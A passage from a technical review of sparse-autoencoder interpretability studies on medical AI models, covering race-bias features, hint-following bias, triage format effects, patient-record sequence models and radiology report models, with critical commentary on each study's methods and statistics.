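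In a follow-up, *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) looked for individual features that encode race. They used GemmaScope dictionaries of about 16,000 features for the two-billion-parameter and nine-billion-parameter versions of Gemma-2. They trained a classifier to predict from MIMIC-III discharge summaries whether a patient was Black or white. Only 4.3 per cent of the summaries mentioned race.

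In both models, the most predictive feature (AUC 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one) responded to terms such as "African-American", but also to cocaine use, incarceration and gunshot wounds. These concepts are related in the training text, so the feature may represent a stereotype that links them, although it could also be called polysemantic because the concepts are different.

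Ahsan and Wallace also found that public feature labels can be misleading in hospital text, which may be true of the "footwear" label in the kidney-injury classifier. One feature was labeled "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs", but in discharge summaries it responded to replacing heart valves and tubes. They therefore wrote new labels based on clinical passages.

Raising the race feature increased the share of predictions that a patient would become belligerent by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Raising a feature for white patients changed that share by −1 and 9 points, respectively. None of the models' written explanations mentioned race as a reason.

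Next, Ahsan and Wallace removed the feature while the models wrote vignettes, and compared this with telling the models to avoid stereotypes. The table shows the share of patients who were Black.

| Condition | Model | Before | With instruction | Feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 2B | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| Gestational hypertension | 2B | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 9B | 99% | 84% | 73% |

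Removing one feature did better than the instruction in all three cases. However, the edit also replaced the models' activations with SAE reconstructions. Running the models on unedited reconstructions would show how much of the change came from this replacement.

The method was much less effective on clinical tasks, such as judging from a hospital summary whether a patient was at risk of fibroids. Ahsan and Wallace gave the models the same text with the patient described as either Black or white, and compared how strongly the models favoured "Yes" over "No". They then removed seven race-related features from the smaller model or nine from the larger one. The racial gap narrowed by about a tenth for fibroids and a sixth for gestational hypertension, but did not change in the other three tests. Removing features at five layers at once didn't help. An instruction in the prompt significantly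 reduced the gap in four of the five tests, but overcorrected in the fifth.

Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race may be more dispersed, and more entangled with clinical concepts, in realistic tasks. Their result supports this more strongly than if they had removed only one feature and the answer had not changed. But they chose features by their labels, so they could have missed features that carry information about race but have clinical labels.

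### Features for following a wrong hint

A model that answers a question correctly may also switch to a wrong answer when a hint suggests it. *Probing Bias Formation in Medical LLMs through Activation Steering* (Ayadi and Hautli-Janisz, 2026) examined this in MedGemma-27B using BiasMedQA, a set of 1,273 questions from American medical licensing exams with versions that contain misleading hints. The hint used in the study stated that most of the reader's colleagues believed a particular wrong answer. On 135 questions (10.6 per cent), the model answered correctly without the hint but chose the suggested answer with it.

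The researchers compared the activations with and without the hint, using dictionaries of 16,384 features with about 10 to 20 active per token. Feature 14444 changed the most at layers 27 and 28, but hundreds of others also changed. Removing or reducing the features that changed the most corrected none of the answers. The paper names only feature 14444 and doesn't give the number of features removed.

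Ayadi and Hautli-Janisz conclude that the bias is highly distributed and carried by a changing set of features. As evidence, they compare the 100 most affected features in neighbouring layers. Layers 26 and 27 had about 50 of these features in common, an overlap of 33 per cent (shared features divided by all distinct features in the two lists).

This comparison is hard to interpret because each layer has its own dictionary, so feature 14444 at layer 27 need not correspond to feature 14444 at layer 28. If the numbering were unrelated, two lists of 100 features would share fewer than one number on average, so the numbering must be partly aligned, perhaps because the dictionaries' training started from the same values. But without a check on how well it is aligned, a low overlap can't show that the model has moved the concept to different features.

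The overall direction of the difference was much more stable, remaining similar from layer 26 to layer 35. This is compatible with a fairly simple encoding. If a model represents a hint along a single direction that the dictionary lacks, the SAE has to approximate that direction with several features, so the hint would appear distributed even though the model used only one direction.

Steering with the whole direction did correct some biased answers. Ayadi and Hautli-Janisz averaged the difference between the two versions over all 135 cases and subtracted twice this average, one layer at a time. This corrected almost none of the biased answers before layer 20 but 21.9 per cent of them at layer 29, where the model kept 91.2 per cent of its correct answers to questions without the hint.

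They then divided the cases into two groups by the similarity of their activation differences and used a separate direction for each group. This raised the correction rate for biased answers to 29.2 per cent, but it also made 27.0 per cent of the originally correct answers wrong. Steering would therefore make the model worse in practice unless misleading hints were very common.

The evidence for two forms of the bias is also weak. The plotted cases don't form two clear groups, and average sentence length differed by less than one word (13.8 and 13.0). Of the three text measures reported, only this one differed significantly, and its p-value of 0.024 would not be significant after a standard correction for three tests. Ayadi and Hautli-Janisz also calculated the steering directions from the cases they wanted to correct. Testing the directions on new questions would show how much of the improvement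 depends on using the answers to the original cases.

### Exam errors and features for reasoning

A model's errors need checking before anyone looks for their cause inside the model. *Benchmark Integrity and Reasoning-Trace Errors in Medical Question Answering* (Liu, Liu and Wright, 2026) audits MedQA, the exam set on which BiasMedQA is based. OpenAI's o1 answered 63 of the 1,273 MedQA test questions incorrectly. The researchers traced these 63 questions to their original websites and found that 14 lacked a necessary figure and 12 had ambiguities that the websites had since corrected.

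About 41 per cent of o1's apparent errors on MedQA were problems with the test. In one question, a baby had a heart murmur and trouble feeding, and the expected answer was a deletion on chromosome 22. The original website had since added that the baby had tetany (muscle spasms), which points to this deletion and away from the effects of alcohol in pregnancy, but the MedQA version still lacked this clue.

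Two of the researchers sorted the other 37 errors into four categories: combining information, choosing treatment, reaching a diagnosis and applying basic principles. They then looked for related features in a different model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. This is a small Llama model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a larger model that writes out its reasoning before answering.

They trained an SAE on layer 19 activations, using chat logs, general reasoning and correct reasoning about MedQA training questions. To find reasoning features, they scored each feature on how strongly it activated near words from a preset list of reasoning words, penalizing features that responded to only a few of them. They examined the 100 highest-scoring features and amplified selected ones while the model answered questions.

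At a steering strength of 2, accuracy on MedQA rose from 56.8 to 59.7 per cent, or about 37 more correct answers. At the same strength, accuracy on PubMedQA, which asks questions about research abstracts, rose from 70.8 to 73.9 per cent. Accuracy also tended to rise on MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance questions.

This shows that changing a few features can affect performance, but not that the model's reasoning errors come from those features. Steering also made the written reasoning much longer. Liu and colleagues found no significant correlation between length and accuracy, but increasing randomly chosen features by the same amount would better test whether the choice of features mattered.

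They also report that the features' functions match the error categories. The match is suggestive at best, because the same two people labelled the features and developed the categories. The errors came from o1, which answered 95 per cent of MedQA questions correctly, while the features came from a much weaker model.

### Urgency in the case and in the answer

A test's format can also hide what a model can do. Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, gave three models 60 descriptions of patients who wanted to know how soon to seek care. The models either chose among four levels of urgency, lettered A to D, or answered freely. Two language models then assigned each free answer to one of the four levels.

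The researchers also trained probes on SAE features to detect whether emergency care was an acceptable answer. They tested the probes on the patient's description and on the last token before the model's answer.

| | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, multiple choice | 55.0% | 81.7% | 75.0% |
| Accuracy, free text | 71.7% | 71.7% | 68.3% |
| Probe AUC, description | 0.954 | 0.993 | 0.999 |
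| Probe AUC, last token, multiple choice | 0.871 | 0.836 | 0.525 |
| Probe AUC, last token, free text | 0.879 | 0.796 | 0.485 |

The smaller Gemma model did better in free text, while the other two did better with multiple choice, although Qwen's difference could be due to chance (p = 0.45). In 14 cases, the smaller Gemma model was wrong only in multiple choice. Each time, it chose B (a visit in the next few weeks) when the right answer was C (a visit within 24 to 48 hours). In free text, it recommended C in 13 of those 14 cases.

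Fraile Navarro and colleagues then changed which letter went with which answer. The smaller model's accuracy rose to an average of 69.8 per cent across the other 23 arrangements, almost the same as in free text. Much of its apparent lack of medical knowledge therefore came from how the answers were lettered. Rearranging the letters made little difference to the other two models.

The probe scores for the description were bound to be almost identical in the two formats. All three models process text from left to right, so the options that follow a description can't change its activations, as Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge. The scores do show that information about urgency was available before the answer, though some of it may come from words such as "chest pain".

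Three features chosen because they respond to medical text were inactive at the last token in every case. Features that were most active on the instructions and answer options accounted for more than 91 per cent of the direct contribution to the answer letters in both Gemma models. The researchers take this as evidence that the format affects how the models convert clinical information into an answer.

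However, the probe scores fell in free text too, so the fall can't by itself explain why the formats gave different results. For Qwen, the probe was at chance on the last token, yet the model chose an acceptable letter from that token 75 per cent of the time. The information must have reached the answer in a form the probe missed, or through attention in the five layers above the one tested. The SAE also reconstructed Qwen's activations poorly, with an error of about 34 per cent.

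### Why a failed edit is weak evidence

An edit can fail because it is too small. Fraile Navarro and colleagues removed three features associated with the multiple-choice format from the smaller Gemma model, but this took away only about 0.4 per cent of an activation's length on average, which they say was too little to change an answer. Even at the highest strength, steering away from the format changed only two of the 60 answers, and the push was still less than 7 per cent of the activation's length. These failures provide almost no information about whether the encoding is distributed.

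*Interpretability without actionability* reports a more complete failure. The researchers found 3,695 features associated with clinical hazards in Qwen 2.5 7B and set the top 20 to the average strengths they had when the model correctly detected a hazard. This didn't change the result in any of the 144 hazard cases, and neither did changing random features. The researchers infer that later layers compensated for the edit.

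A poor SAE dictionary could explain the same result. The SAE was trained on only 62,662 tokens and used an average of 1,455 features per token, so it was hardly sparse. The researchers also tested the SAE edits only at layer 14, whereas pushing along a different direction at layer 23 corrected 19 of the 79 missed hazards. The number of missed hazards depended on how the researchers scored the answers, because refining the keyword search raised the measured detection rate from 45 to 73 per cent with no change to the model.

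An experiment that removes one feature and counts changed answers can't show whether a concept is spread over many features. For example, a model might report a hazard when a score is above 0.5. If ten features each add 0.1, removing one lowers the score from 1 to 0.9 and the answer stays the same. If instead either of two features can raise the score to 1 by itself, removing one also leaves the answer unchanged, because the other is a backup. Only the first encoding spreads the concept over many features.

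Researchers can distinguish the two cases by measuring the score as they remove more features. In the first case, the score falls by 0.1 with each removal, and the answer changes after five. In the second, the score stays at 1 until both features are gone. Ayadi and Hautli-Janisz counted changed answers, so they could have missed a gradual fall. They also removed features at layers 27 and 28, although their best steering result came from layer 29. Their dictionaries were made for Gemma 3, not MedGemma. Removing increasingly large groups of features at layer 29, with an SAE trained on MedGemma, would give much better evidence about how distributed the bias is.

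For the triage models, Fraile Navarro and colleagues plan to patch activations between matched runs at the last token. Copying the whole activation could avoid both the dictionary's errors and edits that are too small. They could then patch smaller and smaller parts to see how much of the activation is needed to change the answer.

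## Models trained on patient records instead of prose

The language models discussed so far read words, so some of the mixing in their features may come from language itself. A word can have several meanings, and a tokenizer can split a drug's name into meaningless pieces. Some clinical models instead read a patient's record as a sequence of coded events, which removes most of this ambiguity.

FlatASCEND is a small transformer (14.5 million parameters) trained on patient records. It predicts the next event in a record and the time until that event. Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026) describe how the model works in *FlatASCEND* and decompose its activations in a companion paper, *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026).

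### How a record becomes tokens

Each event becomes one token, such as DX:SEPSIS for a diagnosis or MED:METFORMIN for a drug. A laboratory token combines the test with one of five levels. For example, LAB:HBA1C:Q4 means a result in the second-highest fifth for HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar. The standard vocabulary has 220 tokens: 150 for laboratory results (30 tests at five levels), 32 for drug classes, 22 for diagnoses and 16 for items such as age, sex and death.

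The activation that enters the first layer for a laboratory result is

x = e_test + e_level + t

where t depends on the time since the previous event. All tests share the same five level vectors, so a very high troponin and a very high white-cell count have a component in common before the model has computed anything.

Other record models represent events differently. According to Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, ETHOS uses up to seven tokens per event, while STraTS takes each event's exact value and time as input.

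Coded events can still be ambiguous. A single token for "anticoagulant" covers drugs that work in different ways, so a feature for that token necessarily mixes them. A treatment token can also indicate the problem being treated. Insulin lowers blood sugar, but Sainsbury and colleagues found that FlatASCEND predicts higher blood sugar after an insulin token, because doctors prescribe insulin to patients whose blood sugar is high. A feature that responds to both insulin and high blood sugar may therefore accurately reflect medical practice.

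### From one token to thirty

Sainsbury and colleagues trained TopK SAEs at ten points in the model, from the input to the final output, each with 3,072 features and 16 active per token. They trained a separate set for each of two datasets, INSPECT (about 19,000 Stanford outpatients) and MIMIC-IV (425,000 hospital admissions). They call MIMIC-IV intensive-care data, but it also covers ordinary wards. That would explain why only 2.6 per cent of these patients died, compared with 14.4 per cent in the 46,140 intensive-care episodes that Yeo and colleagues took from MIMIC-IV.

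The features became much broader with depth. These figures are for INSPECT:

| | Input | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Features that respond to one token type | 45.7% | 0.5% |
| Average token types per feature | 2.9 | 29.9 |
| Features confined to one category | 85.3% | 4.4% |

The categories are broad groups such as laboratory results, drugs and diagnoses. Few features at layer 6 activate on only one category, but 92.2 per cent have more than half of their activations in a single category. Sainsbury and colleagues take this as a sign of coherence.

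That threshold is too easy to pass because laboratory results make up 150 of the 220 token types. A feature that responded equally to 30 randomly chosen types would have about a 98 per cent chance of drawing more than half its activations from laboratory results. At layer 6, 61.9 per cent of features draw over 80 per cent of their activations from one category, which is stronger evidence because only about 4 per cent of the random features would do so. A proper baseline would also account for how often each token occurs. In MIMIC-IV, drugs and diagnoses make up only about 14 per cent of events, so almost any feature there would respond mainly to laboratory results.

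The average of 29.9 may also make the features look broader than they are. A feature that responds to warfarin 84 per cent of the time and to 29 other tokens once each has the same count as one that responds equally to all 30.

### The explained-variance curve

The SAEs reconstructed the input almost perfectly and did worse at deeper layers.

| Point in the model | INSPECT | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|
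| Input | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Layer 3 | 0.891 | 0.919 |
| Layer 6 | 0.848 | 0.895 |
| Layer 8 | 0.857 | 0.886 |
| Final output | 0.860 | 0.884 |

Perfect reconstruction at the input is unsurprising, because the dictionary has about 14 features for every token type. In later layers, attention adds the patient's history, so the same token can have very different activations in two patients, and 16 active features are no longer enough to describe them all. Allowing 32 active features at layer 6 raised explained variance on INSPECT from 0.848 to 0.939, but doubling the size of the dictionary raised it only to 0.851. Activations at this depth therefore seem to combine more directions than those at the input. In text models, how well a single feature separated ICD chapters did not change comparably with depth.

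Explained variance follows a U-shaped curve only in INSPECT, where it is lowest at layer 6 and then recovers by just 0.012. In MIMIC-IV it falls at every step, although Sainsbury and colleagues describe the same U-shaped curve in both datasets. Some recovery would make sense, because FlatASCEND scores possible next events by comparing its final activation with the token embeddings, which should pull that activation back towards single tokens. Retraining the SAEs with new seeds would show whether such a small rise is reliable.

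Individual features were not very reliable. Only 21 per cent of those at layer 6 reappeared across three seeds, compared with 42 per cent at the input. Having 14 features per token type may explain why even the input figure is low, since the SAE can then divide the tokens in many ways.

### Predicting deaths

To find out whether the features keep clinically useful information, Sainsbury and colleagues averaged each one over a patient's record and trained a logistic regression to predict death. They did the same with the raw activations at layer 6 and with counts of each token. They also ran the test on eICU, a dataset from 208 American hospitals. FlatASCEND had not been trained on eICU, but the SAE and the classifiers had.

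| Dataset | Part of the record used | SAE features | Raw activations | Token counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV | First 48 hours | 0.836 | 0.914 | 0.864 |
| eICU | First 48 hours | 0.871 | 0.880 | 0.827 |
| INSPECT | First year | 0.697 | 0.800 | 0.785 |
| MIMIC-IV | Whole record | 0.997 | 0.975 | 0.945 |
| eICU | Whole record | 0.998 | 0.967 | 0.855 |
| INSPECT | Whole record | 0.929 | 0.811 | 0.767 |

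The numbers are AUCs. The SAE features scored higher only on whole records, which include the last events before death. Sainsbury and colleagues warn that these events can reveal the outcome. They removed the death token from the token counts but don't describe doing the same for the SAE features. If the token was still included, a single feature for it could explain an AUC of 0.998.

On the early part of the record, the SAE did worse than the raw activations every time, and in two of three datasets it also did worse than counting tokens. The INSPECT comparison is based on only 41 deaths, but the gap in MIMIC-IV is large.

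The SAE features shouldn't lose this much accuracy. Because the decoder only adds up directions, a linear classifier on the averaged features could recover most of what it would get from the raw activations. The loss must come from variance the SAE missed or from overfitting by a classifier with 3,072 inputs instead of 384.

Overfitting would also explain why Sainsbury and colleagues found that SAE features predicted length of stay poorly. They concluded that sparse features suit events, such as death, better than quantities. On INSPECT, the raw activations reached an R² of 0.673. The SAE features reached 0.133 with 16 active features per token and −0.152 with 128, which is worse than always guessing the average. More active features improve the reconstruction, so they should have made length of stay easier to predict.

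An attempt to edit the features was inconclusive. In their paper on the model, Sainsbury and colleagues had found that adding warfarin to a record raised FlatASCEND's predictions of INR, a measure of how slowly blood clots, by about 0.05 of a level. In the SAE study, they suppressed the features that respond to high INR and applied only the resulting change to the model's activations, so that the SAE's reconstruction errors had no effect. The strongest edit lowered warfarin's effect by 0.14, but suppressing random sets of features lowered it by 0.055 on average, enough to cancel the original effect. The chosen features' effect stayed within the random range in all four experiments.

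### Groupings that cross ICD chapters

*Probing Clinical Concepts in an EHR Foundation Model via Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, examined another transformer trained on MIMIC-IV events. A language model labelled the SAE features, and the resulting groups differed from those of the ICD. The researchers also found single features that they consider possible matches for known syndromes (sets of findings that tend to occur together).

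One would expect this from a model trained to predict events. The ICD groups diseases mostly by organ or cause, but grouping whatever occurs together helps a model predict. For example, diabetes, kidney failure and high blood pressure are in three different ICD chapters, but many patients have all three, so one feature for the combination could be useful.

The labels alone can't show that such a feature represents a syndrome, so the researchers checked the features against held-out ICD diagnoses. They also used activation patching to show that features in earlier layers affect the syndrome features in later ones. Both results are useful, but the patching result doesn't rule out a feature that mixes unrelated conditions, because that feature would also respond to earlier features for its parts.

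Yeo and colleagues build broad concepts into the SAE. Each of their 1,280 dictionary entries specifies a set of measurements and up to four periods of a 48-hour stay in which those measurements matter. Four clinicians gave the entries average plausibility ratings of 4.07 to 4.40, apparently out of 5. However, training rewards entries that stay within one organ system, so some of the entries' coherence comes from the design and doesn't show how the underlying model organises its knowledge.

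*INTERVenE* (2026) avoids much of the naming problem by training a model on tokens that are already clinical concepts, such as states and trends. The researchers traced a risk score back to these tokens using a transcoder, which resembles an SAE but predicts an MLP's output from its input. Because the tokens already have clinical names, the method can identify which events influenced a prediction without establishing what any learned feature means.

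### Glyph: testing features against future disease

In *Glyph*, Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026) used SAE features to look for early signs of disease. They studied patients who had abdominal CT scans, training separate SAEs on the activations of three models, one each for scans, radiology reports and laboratory results. Only the reports are prose. The SAEs had 343 features for scans, 3,315 for reports and 627 for laboratory results.

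They tested each of the 4,285 features against 141 diseases that patients developed one to four years after the scan, or 604,185 pairs. With so many tests, about 30,000 would fall below the usual threshold of p = 0.05 by chance, so they required p to be below 0.05/604,185. At the first hospital, 4,463 pairs involving 397 features met this stricter threshold.

Without retraining the SAEs, Holland and colleagues reproduced 69.3 per cent of the associations in new patients from the same site and 74.3 per cent at a second site. At a third site, where they tested only scans and reports, they reproduced 54.7 per cent. These results are much stronger evidence that the features measure something real about patients than a plausible label would be, but a feature could still measure a mixture of things.

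When Holland and colleagues then adjusted each association for other features and for basic facts such as age and smoking, only 26.8 per cent remained. A feature for ascites (fluid in the abdomen) kept 14 of its 68 associations, probably because many serious illnesses cause ascites. A feature for cirrhosis and swollen veins kept six of its nine associations with liver disease.

They also compared the features with 411 risk markers that an AI agent had found in published papers. For 21 diseases, adding ten features to the published markers raised the average AUC on new patients from 0.749 to 0.774. The AUC for dementia did not improve. The overall improvement shows that the models' activations contain information that the published markers lack. Attributing it to the SAE in particular would require comparing the SAE's features with ten directions from a simpler method, such as PCA.

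### Broad concept or mixture?

A feature is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated clinical situations, which can't be determined from the number of tokens it responds to. Heart failure, for example, has many signs and treatments, and a good heart-failure feature should respond to most of them, even if that means thirty tokens.

Sainsbury and colleagues used their categories to judge coherence, but acknowledge that this is a weaker standard than monosemanticity. It can also give the wrong answer. A feature for high sodium and high troponin would count as coherent because both are laboratory results, even though it mixes two problems. Feature 696 in MIMIC-IV responds to benzodiazepines, opioids and propofol, which doctors use together to sedate patients on ventilators. If it also responded to ventilator settings and blood gases, it would be a better feature for intensive care but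 would count as less coherent because it crossed categories.

Feature 2187 is harder to classify. It responds most to very high troponin, which accounts for 30 per cent of its activations, but also to very high white-cell counts and to electrolyte replacement. It predicted death better than any other feature. It may represent a severe heart attack, or severe illness in general. Because all tests share the same level vectors, it may also respond partly to very high results of any kind.

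Context could help show whether feature 2187 responds to a wider clinical situation or to a mixture of concepts. Suppose 300 of 1,000 electrolyte tokens come from patients with a recent high troponin. If the feature is active on 290 of those 300 and on only 20 of the other 700, it responds to the wider situation. If it is active on nearly all 1,000, it also responds to electrolyte replacement in patients without heart problems, and a mixture becomes more likely.

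Researchers should also look at which events follow the tokens that activate a feature. FlatASCEND learns to predict the next event, so a feature might respond to thirty seemingly unrelated tokens because a potassium test often follows each of them. The feature would then consistently represent "potassium test next". Ablation could check this, because removing the feature should make the model less likely to predict a potassium test, whichever token had activated the feature.

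Glyph also has some features that Holland and colleagues needed several distinct findings to describe, such as one for hardened arteries together with disease of the colon. Another scan feature, I87, was associated with 96 of the 141 diseases, and 52 associations remained after adjustment. It correlates with gallbladder removal, cirrhosis and liver transplants, but none of these fully explains it. Holland and colleagues suggest that it may be a previously unrecognised sign of disease. A feature that combined several findings could produce the same pattern, because it would be associated with the diseases linked to each one.

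They give three possible reasons for mixed features: the underlying model may mix the findings, the SAE may fail to separate them, or the findings may occur together so often that there is little reason to separate them. Retraining the SAE with new seeds or more features would help test the second explanation. The third is easier to test in record models than in models that read prose or scans, because a researcher can delete a high troponin from a record, or move it to another patient's, without rewriting anything else, and see whether feature 2187 still responds to the electrolytes.

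## Radiology models: one finding split over many features

Some of Glyph's features combine several findings, but SAEs for radiology models can also fail by dividing one finding among several features. In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) found signs of this in MAIRA-2, a Microsoft model that writes the findings section of chest X-ray reports. Its image encoder turns each X-ray into 1,369 tokens. A seven-billion-parameter language model takes these tokens as input, along with the reason for the scan and, where available, a side view and the patient's previous X-ray and report.

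### A nested dictionary for MAIRA-2

Bouzid and colleagues trained a Matryoshka SAE on MIMIC-CXR, using activations from the residual stream at layer 15 of 32. It had 16,384 features, with an average of 256 active per token. They chose this design because its nested dictionaries are meant to reduce feature splitting, and because it reconstructed activations best of the three designs they tried. Apart from a small term for inactive features, training minimises

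L = ‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂ₙ‖²

where x̂₁ uses only the features in the smallest dictionary, x̂₂ uses those in the next one up, and x̂ₙ uses them all. If the smallest dictionary has room for only one feature for pleural effusion (fluid around a lung), that feature has to respond to effusions in general. Later features can then add whether the effusion is large or small, left or right.

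The study was a poor test of this idea because Bouzid and colleagues accidentally reversed the group sizes. The smallest dictionary had 8,192 features instead of 1,024, which is large enough for one finding to split over many features. Holland and colleagues tested nested dictionaries for Glyph that started at 128 or 256 features. Bouzid and colleagues think the mistake made their features slightly less interpretable.

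### What the features respond to

GPT-4o described each feature from 50 text passages, half of which activated it strongly. It then used the description to predict which of about 200 other passages would activate the feature. Its predictions had an F1 score above 0.75 for only 288 features (1.8 per cent) and below 0.5 for about 7,500 (46 per cent).

| Type | Label | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Device | Presence or repositioning of pigtail catheters | 0.95 |
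| Finding | Elevation of the hemidiaphragm | 0.97 |
| Finding | Tortuous or calcified aorta | 0.89 |
| Finding | Pleural effusion | 0.84 |
| Comparison | Findings described without reference to earlier images | 0.79 |
| Style | "However" before a possible problem | 0.93 |

Bouzid and colleagues treat an F1 of 0.5 as the score for guessing, since half the test passages are usually positive. But answering "yes" every time would score 0.67, and GPT-4o tended to answer "yes" too often. Many labels that scored between 0.5 and 0.75 may therefore be of little use. For example, seventeen features had the same label about comparing current and earlier images, with an F1 of 0.50.

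Some of these features may have a clear meaning that GPT-4o could not find because it received only text, with a placeholder for each X-ray. A feature that responds to a shadow on the image could therefore look random. But adding the written findings as a description of the image did not produce more interpretable features.

The scores also don't show that the effusion feature responds to effusions on X-rays. The researchers kept only the last of each image's 1,369 tokens, and in one example 176 of 4,348 tokens remained, at most three from images. The dictionary therefore mainly describes how MAIRA-2 processes the text of reports. A more direct test would compare the feature's strength on the image token for patients with and without an effusion.

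Among the 61 features with an F1 above 0.85, Bouzid and colleagues noticed seven apparent repetitions. Two features had labels about atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), and two had the label "elevation of the hemidiaphragm". These could be cases of splitting, but similar labels alone are weak evidence. One atelectasis feature might respond to new cases and the other to old ones, a distinction that a short label can easily omit.

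### Where steering worked

To steer the reports, Bouzid and colleagues added ten times a feature's direction to the activation of every token. They selected 67 features that were likely to work and tested them on 7,906 studies. GPT-4o compared each steered report with the original and scored the intended change and any others.

Steering with the feature for findings described without comparison worked well in one example. "Compared with the prior study, lung volumes are lower" became "Lung volumes are low", and "unchanged" became "unremarkable". Steering with the effusion feature added a small left effusion to another report, as intended, but also changed a possible infection to possible atelectasis.

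Such clean edits were rare. Even the best feature changed only the intended content in 11.3 per cent of reports. The effusion feature produced both intended and unintended changes in 27.4 per cent. Across all features, about 35 per cent of reports did not change. Some of these failures are unavoidable, because steering can't add an effusion to a report that already describes one.

A feature labelled "immediate notification of findings by telephone" changed unrelated content in more than half of reports and almost never added a phone call. In one case, it added a pneumothorax and a second effusion. The label may be wrong. Radiologists phone colleagues about urgent findings, so the feature could represent urgency, which would explain the added pneumothorax.

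Bouzid and colleagues compared steered reports only with unsteered ones, so it is unclear how many of the unwanted changes any steering vector of the same length would have caused. Testing random vectors of that length would help answer this.

### Counting the features for each finding

*Auditing Clinical Concept Fragmentation in Sparse Medical Vision–Language Representations*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, measures splitting directly. Its Concept Fragmentation Score (CFS) is the effective number of features that a dictionary uses for each clinical concept. An effective number gives little weight to features that contribute little. The paper's abstract defines the score only in words, but one standard formula for an effective number is

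N = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₘ²)

where pᵢ is feature i's share of the concept's total activation. If four features each contribute a quarter of the activation for pleural effusion, N is 4. If one contributes 70 per cent and the other three 10 per cent each, N is 1/(0.49 + 0.03), or about 1.9. Another common formula, based on entropy, also gives 4 in the first case but 2.6 in the second.

The paper's training method, HARP, uses radiology reports to reduce fragmentation. It looks up medical terms from each report in the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), which links many medical vocabularies, then aligns the features active on an X-ray with the terms from its report. HARP aligns them in a Poincaré space, a curved space that suits hierarchies because its volume grows exponentially with distance from the centre, much as the number of branches grows in a tree.

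On held-out MIMIC-CXR images, HARP scored 22.3, while a baseline that tied each feature separately to the medical hierarchy in flat space scored 76.9. HARP reconstructed the activations about as well as the baseline. The improvement is large, but an auditor would still have to combine the equivalent of about 22 features to follow one finding. The baseline also used medical terms, so the comparison doesn't show how fragmented findings would be in an ordinary SAE.

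The curved space can't explain the improvement by itself. When the researchers tied each feature separately to points in that space, training collapsed and the score got worse. HARP differs from the flat baseline in its geometry and in aligning all of a study's features together. Aligning whole studies in flat space would show how much the geometry contributes.

The researchers also applied the dictionary trained on MIMIC-CXR, unchanged, to X-rays from Stanford (CheXpert), the US National Institutes of Health (ChestX-ray14) and Indiana University (OpenI). It lowered fragmentation on all three, so the gain is not limited to the Boston hospital. Probes detected findings better on ChestX-ray14 and OpenI and about equally well on CheXpert, so merging features did not make the findings harder to detect.

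A low score doesn't guarantee that features are monosemantic. A dictionary with a single feature that responded to every abnormality would score 1 for effusion, pneumonia and fractures, although the feature couldn't distinguish them. HARP might lead to some of this mixing, because a report's terms apply to the whole study. If effusion and atelectasis usually appear in the same reports, one feature for both could match the terms well.

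Some splitting is useful. Separate features for left and right effusions raise the score, but a surgeon needs to know the side before inserting a drain. The score also doesn't measure whether the model uses a feature when it writes a report.

### Why image models split findings

The way SAEs are trained may partly explain this splitting. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) argues that with a fixed number of active features, a dictionary of mixed features can reconstruct activations better than one of clean concepts. Training may therefore favor features that capture parts of a concept over a single feature that captures all of it.

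The paper's alternative, SPATIAL-SAE, estimates part of each image patch's features from the neighbouring patches. This suits a finding like an effusion, which usually covers several patches. SPATIAL-SAE recovered known concepts better in 288 of 300 tests on artificial data. In the general image model DINOv2, its features matched concepts and regions more closely, but it lost some fine detail. In radiology, that loss might outweigh the gain, because findings such as a hairline fracture or the edge of a small pneumothorax are fine details.

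Findings can also be spread over a model's own neurons. According to *Sparse Concept Channels in Frozen 3D CT Vision Encoders* (2026), about ten neurons in a CT model's output are enough to detect a finding. Setting a finding's neurons to zero lowered its AUC by 0.0060 on average and that of other findings by only 0.00003. The paper concludes that the neurons are selectively necessary. The effect is selective, but it would only lower an AUC of 0.850 to 0.844, so nearly all the information must also be available from other neurons.

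### MedSAE: how many findings share a feature

Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025), in *MedSAE*, measured the reverse of fragmentation: how many findings each feature responds to. They studied MedCLIP, which matches chest X-rays with reports, and expanded the 512 neurons of its image output into 8,192 features. For each feature, they calculated the correlation ρⱼ with each of 14 CheXpert labels and converted these into shares:

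pⱼ = |ρⱼ| / (|ρ₁| + … + |ρ₁₄|)

The entropy of these shares, −Σ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ, is 0 if a feature correlates with a single label and 3.8 bits if it correlates equally with all 14. It averaged 2.25 bits for features and 2.38 for neurons, equivalent to equal correlation with about 4.8 and 5.2 labels, so the SAE features were only slightly more selective than the neurons. Renzulli and colleagues had also chosen the SAE settings that gave the lowest entropy on the same images.

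MedGemma then named the features from the X-rays that activated them most, and tried to use the names to recognise other X-rays that strongly activated the same features. It did this with more than 70 per cent accuracy for 21 distinct feature names, compared with two neuron names. But there were 16 times as many features as neurons, so if every unit was tested, the share that passed 70 per cent was no higher for features (0.26 per cent) than for neurons (0.39 per cent).

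The names suggest that features can both split and mix findings. Four of the 21 describe a right-sided pleural effusion, and nine mention oedema (here, fluid in the lungs). One feature is named "pulmonary edema with cardiomegaly" and another "cardiomegaly with pulmonary edema". Heart failure often causes both an enlarged heart and fluid in the lungs, so a feature for the combination is reasonable, but it is unclear why there are two.

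### Steering three models that write reports

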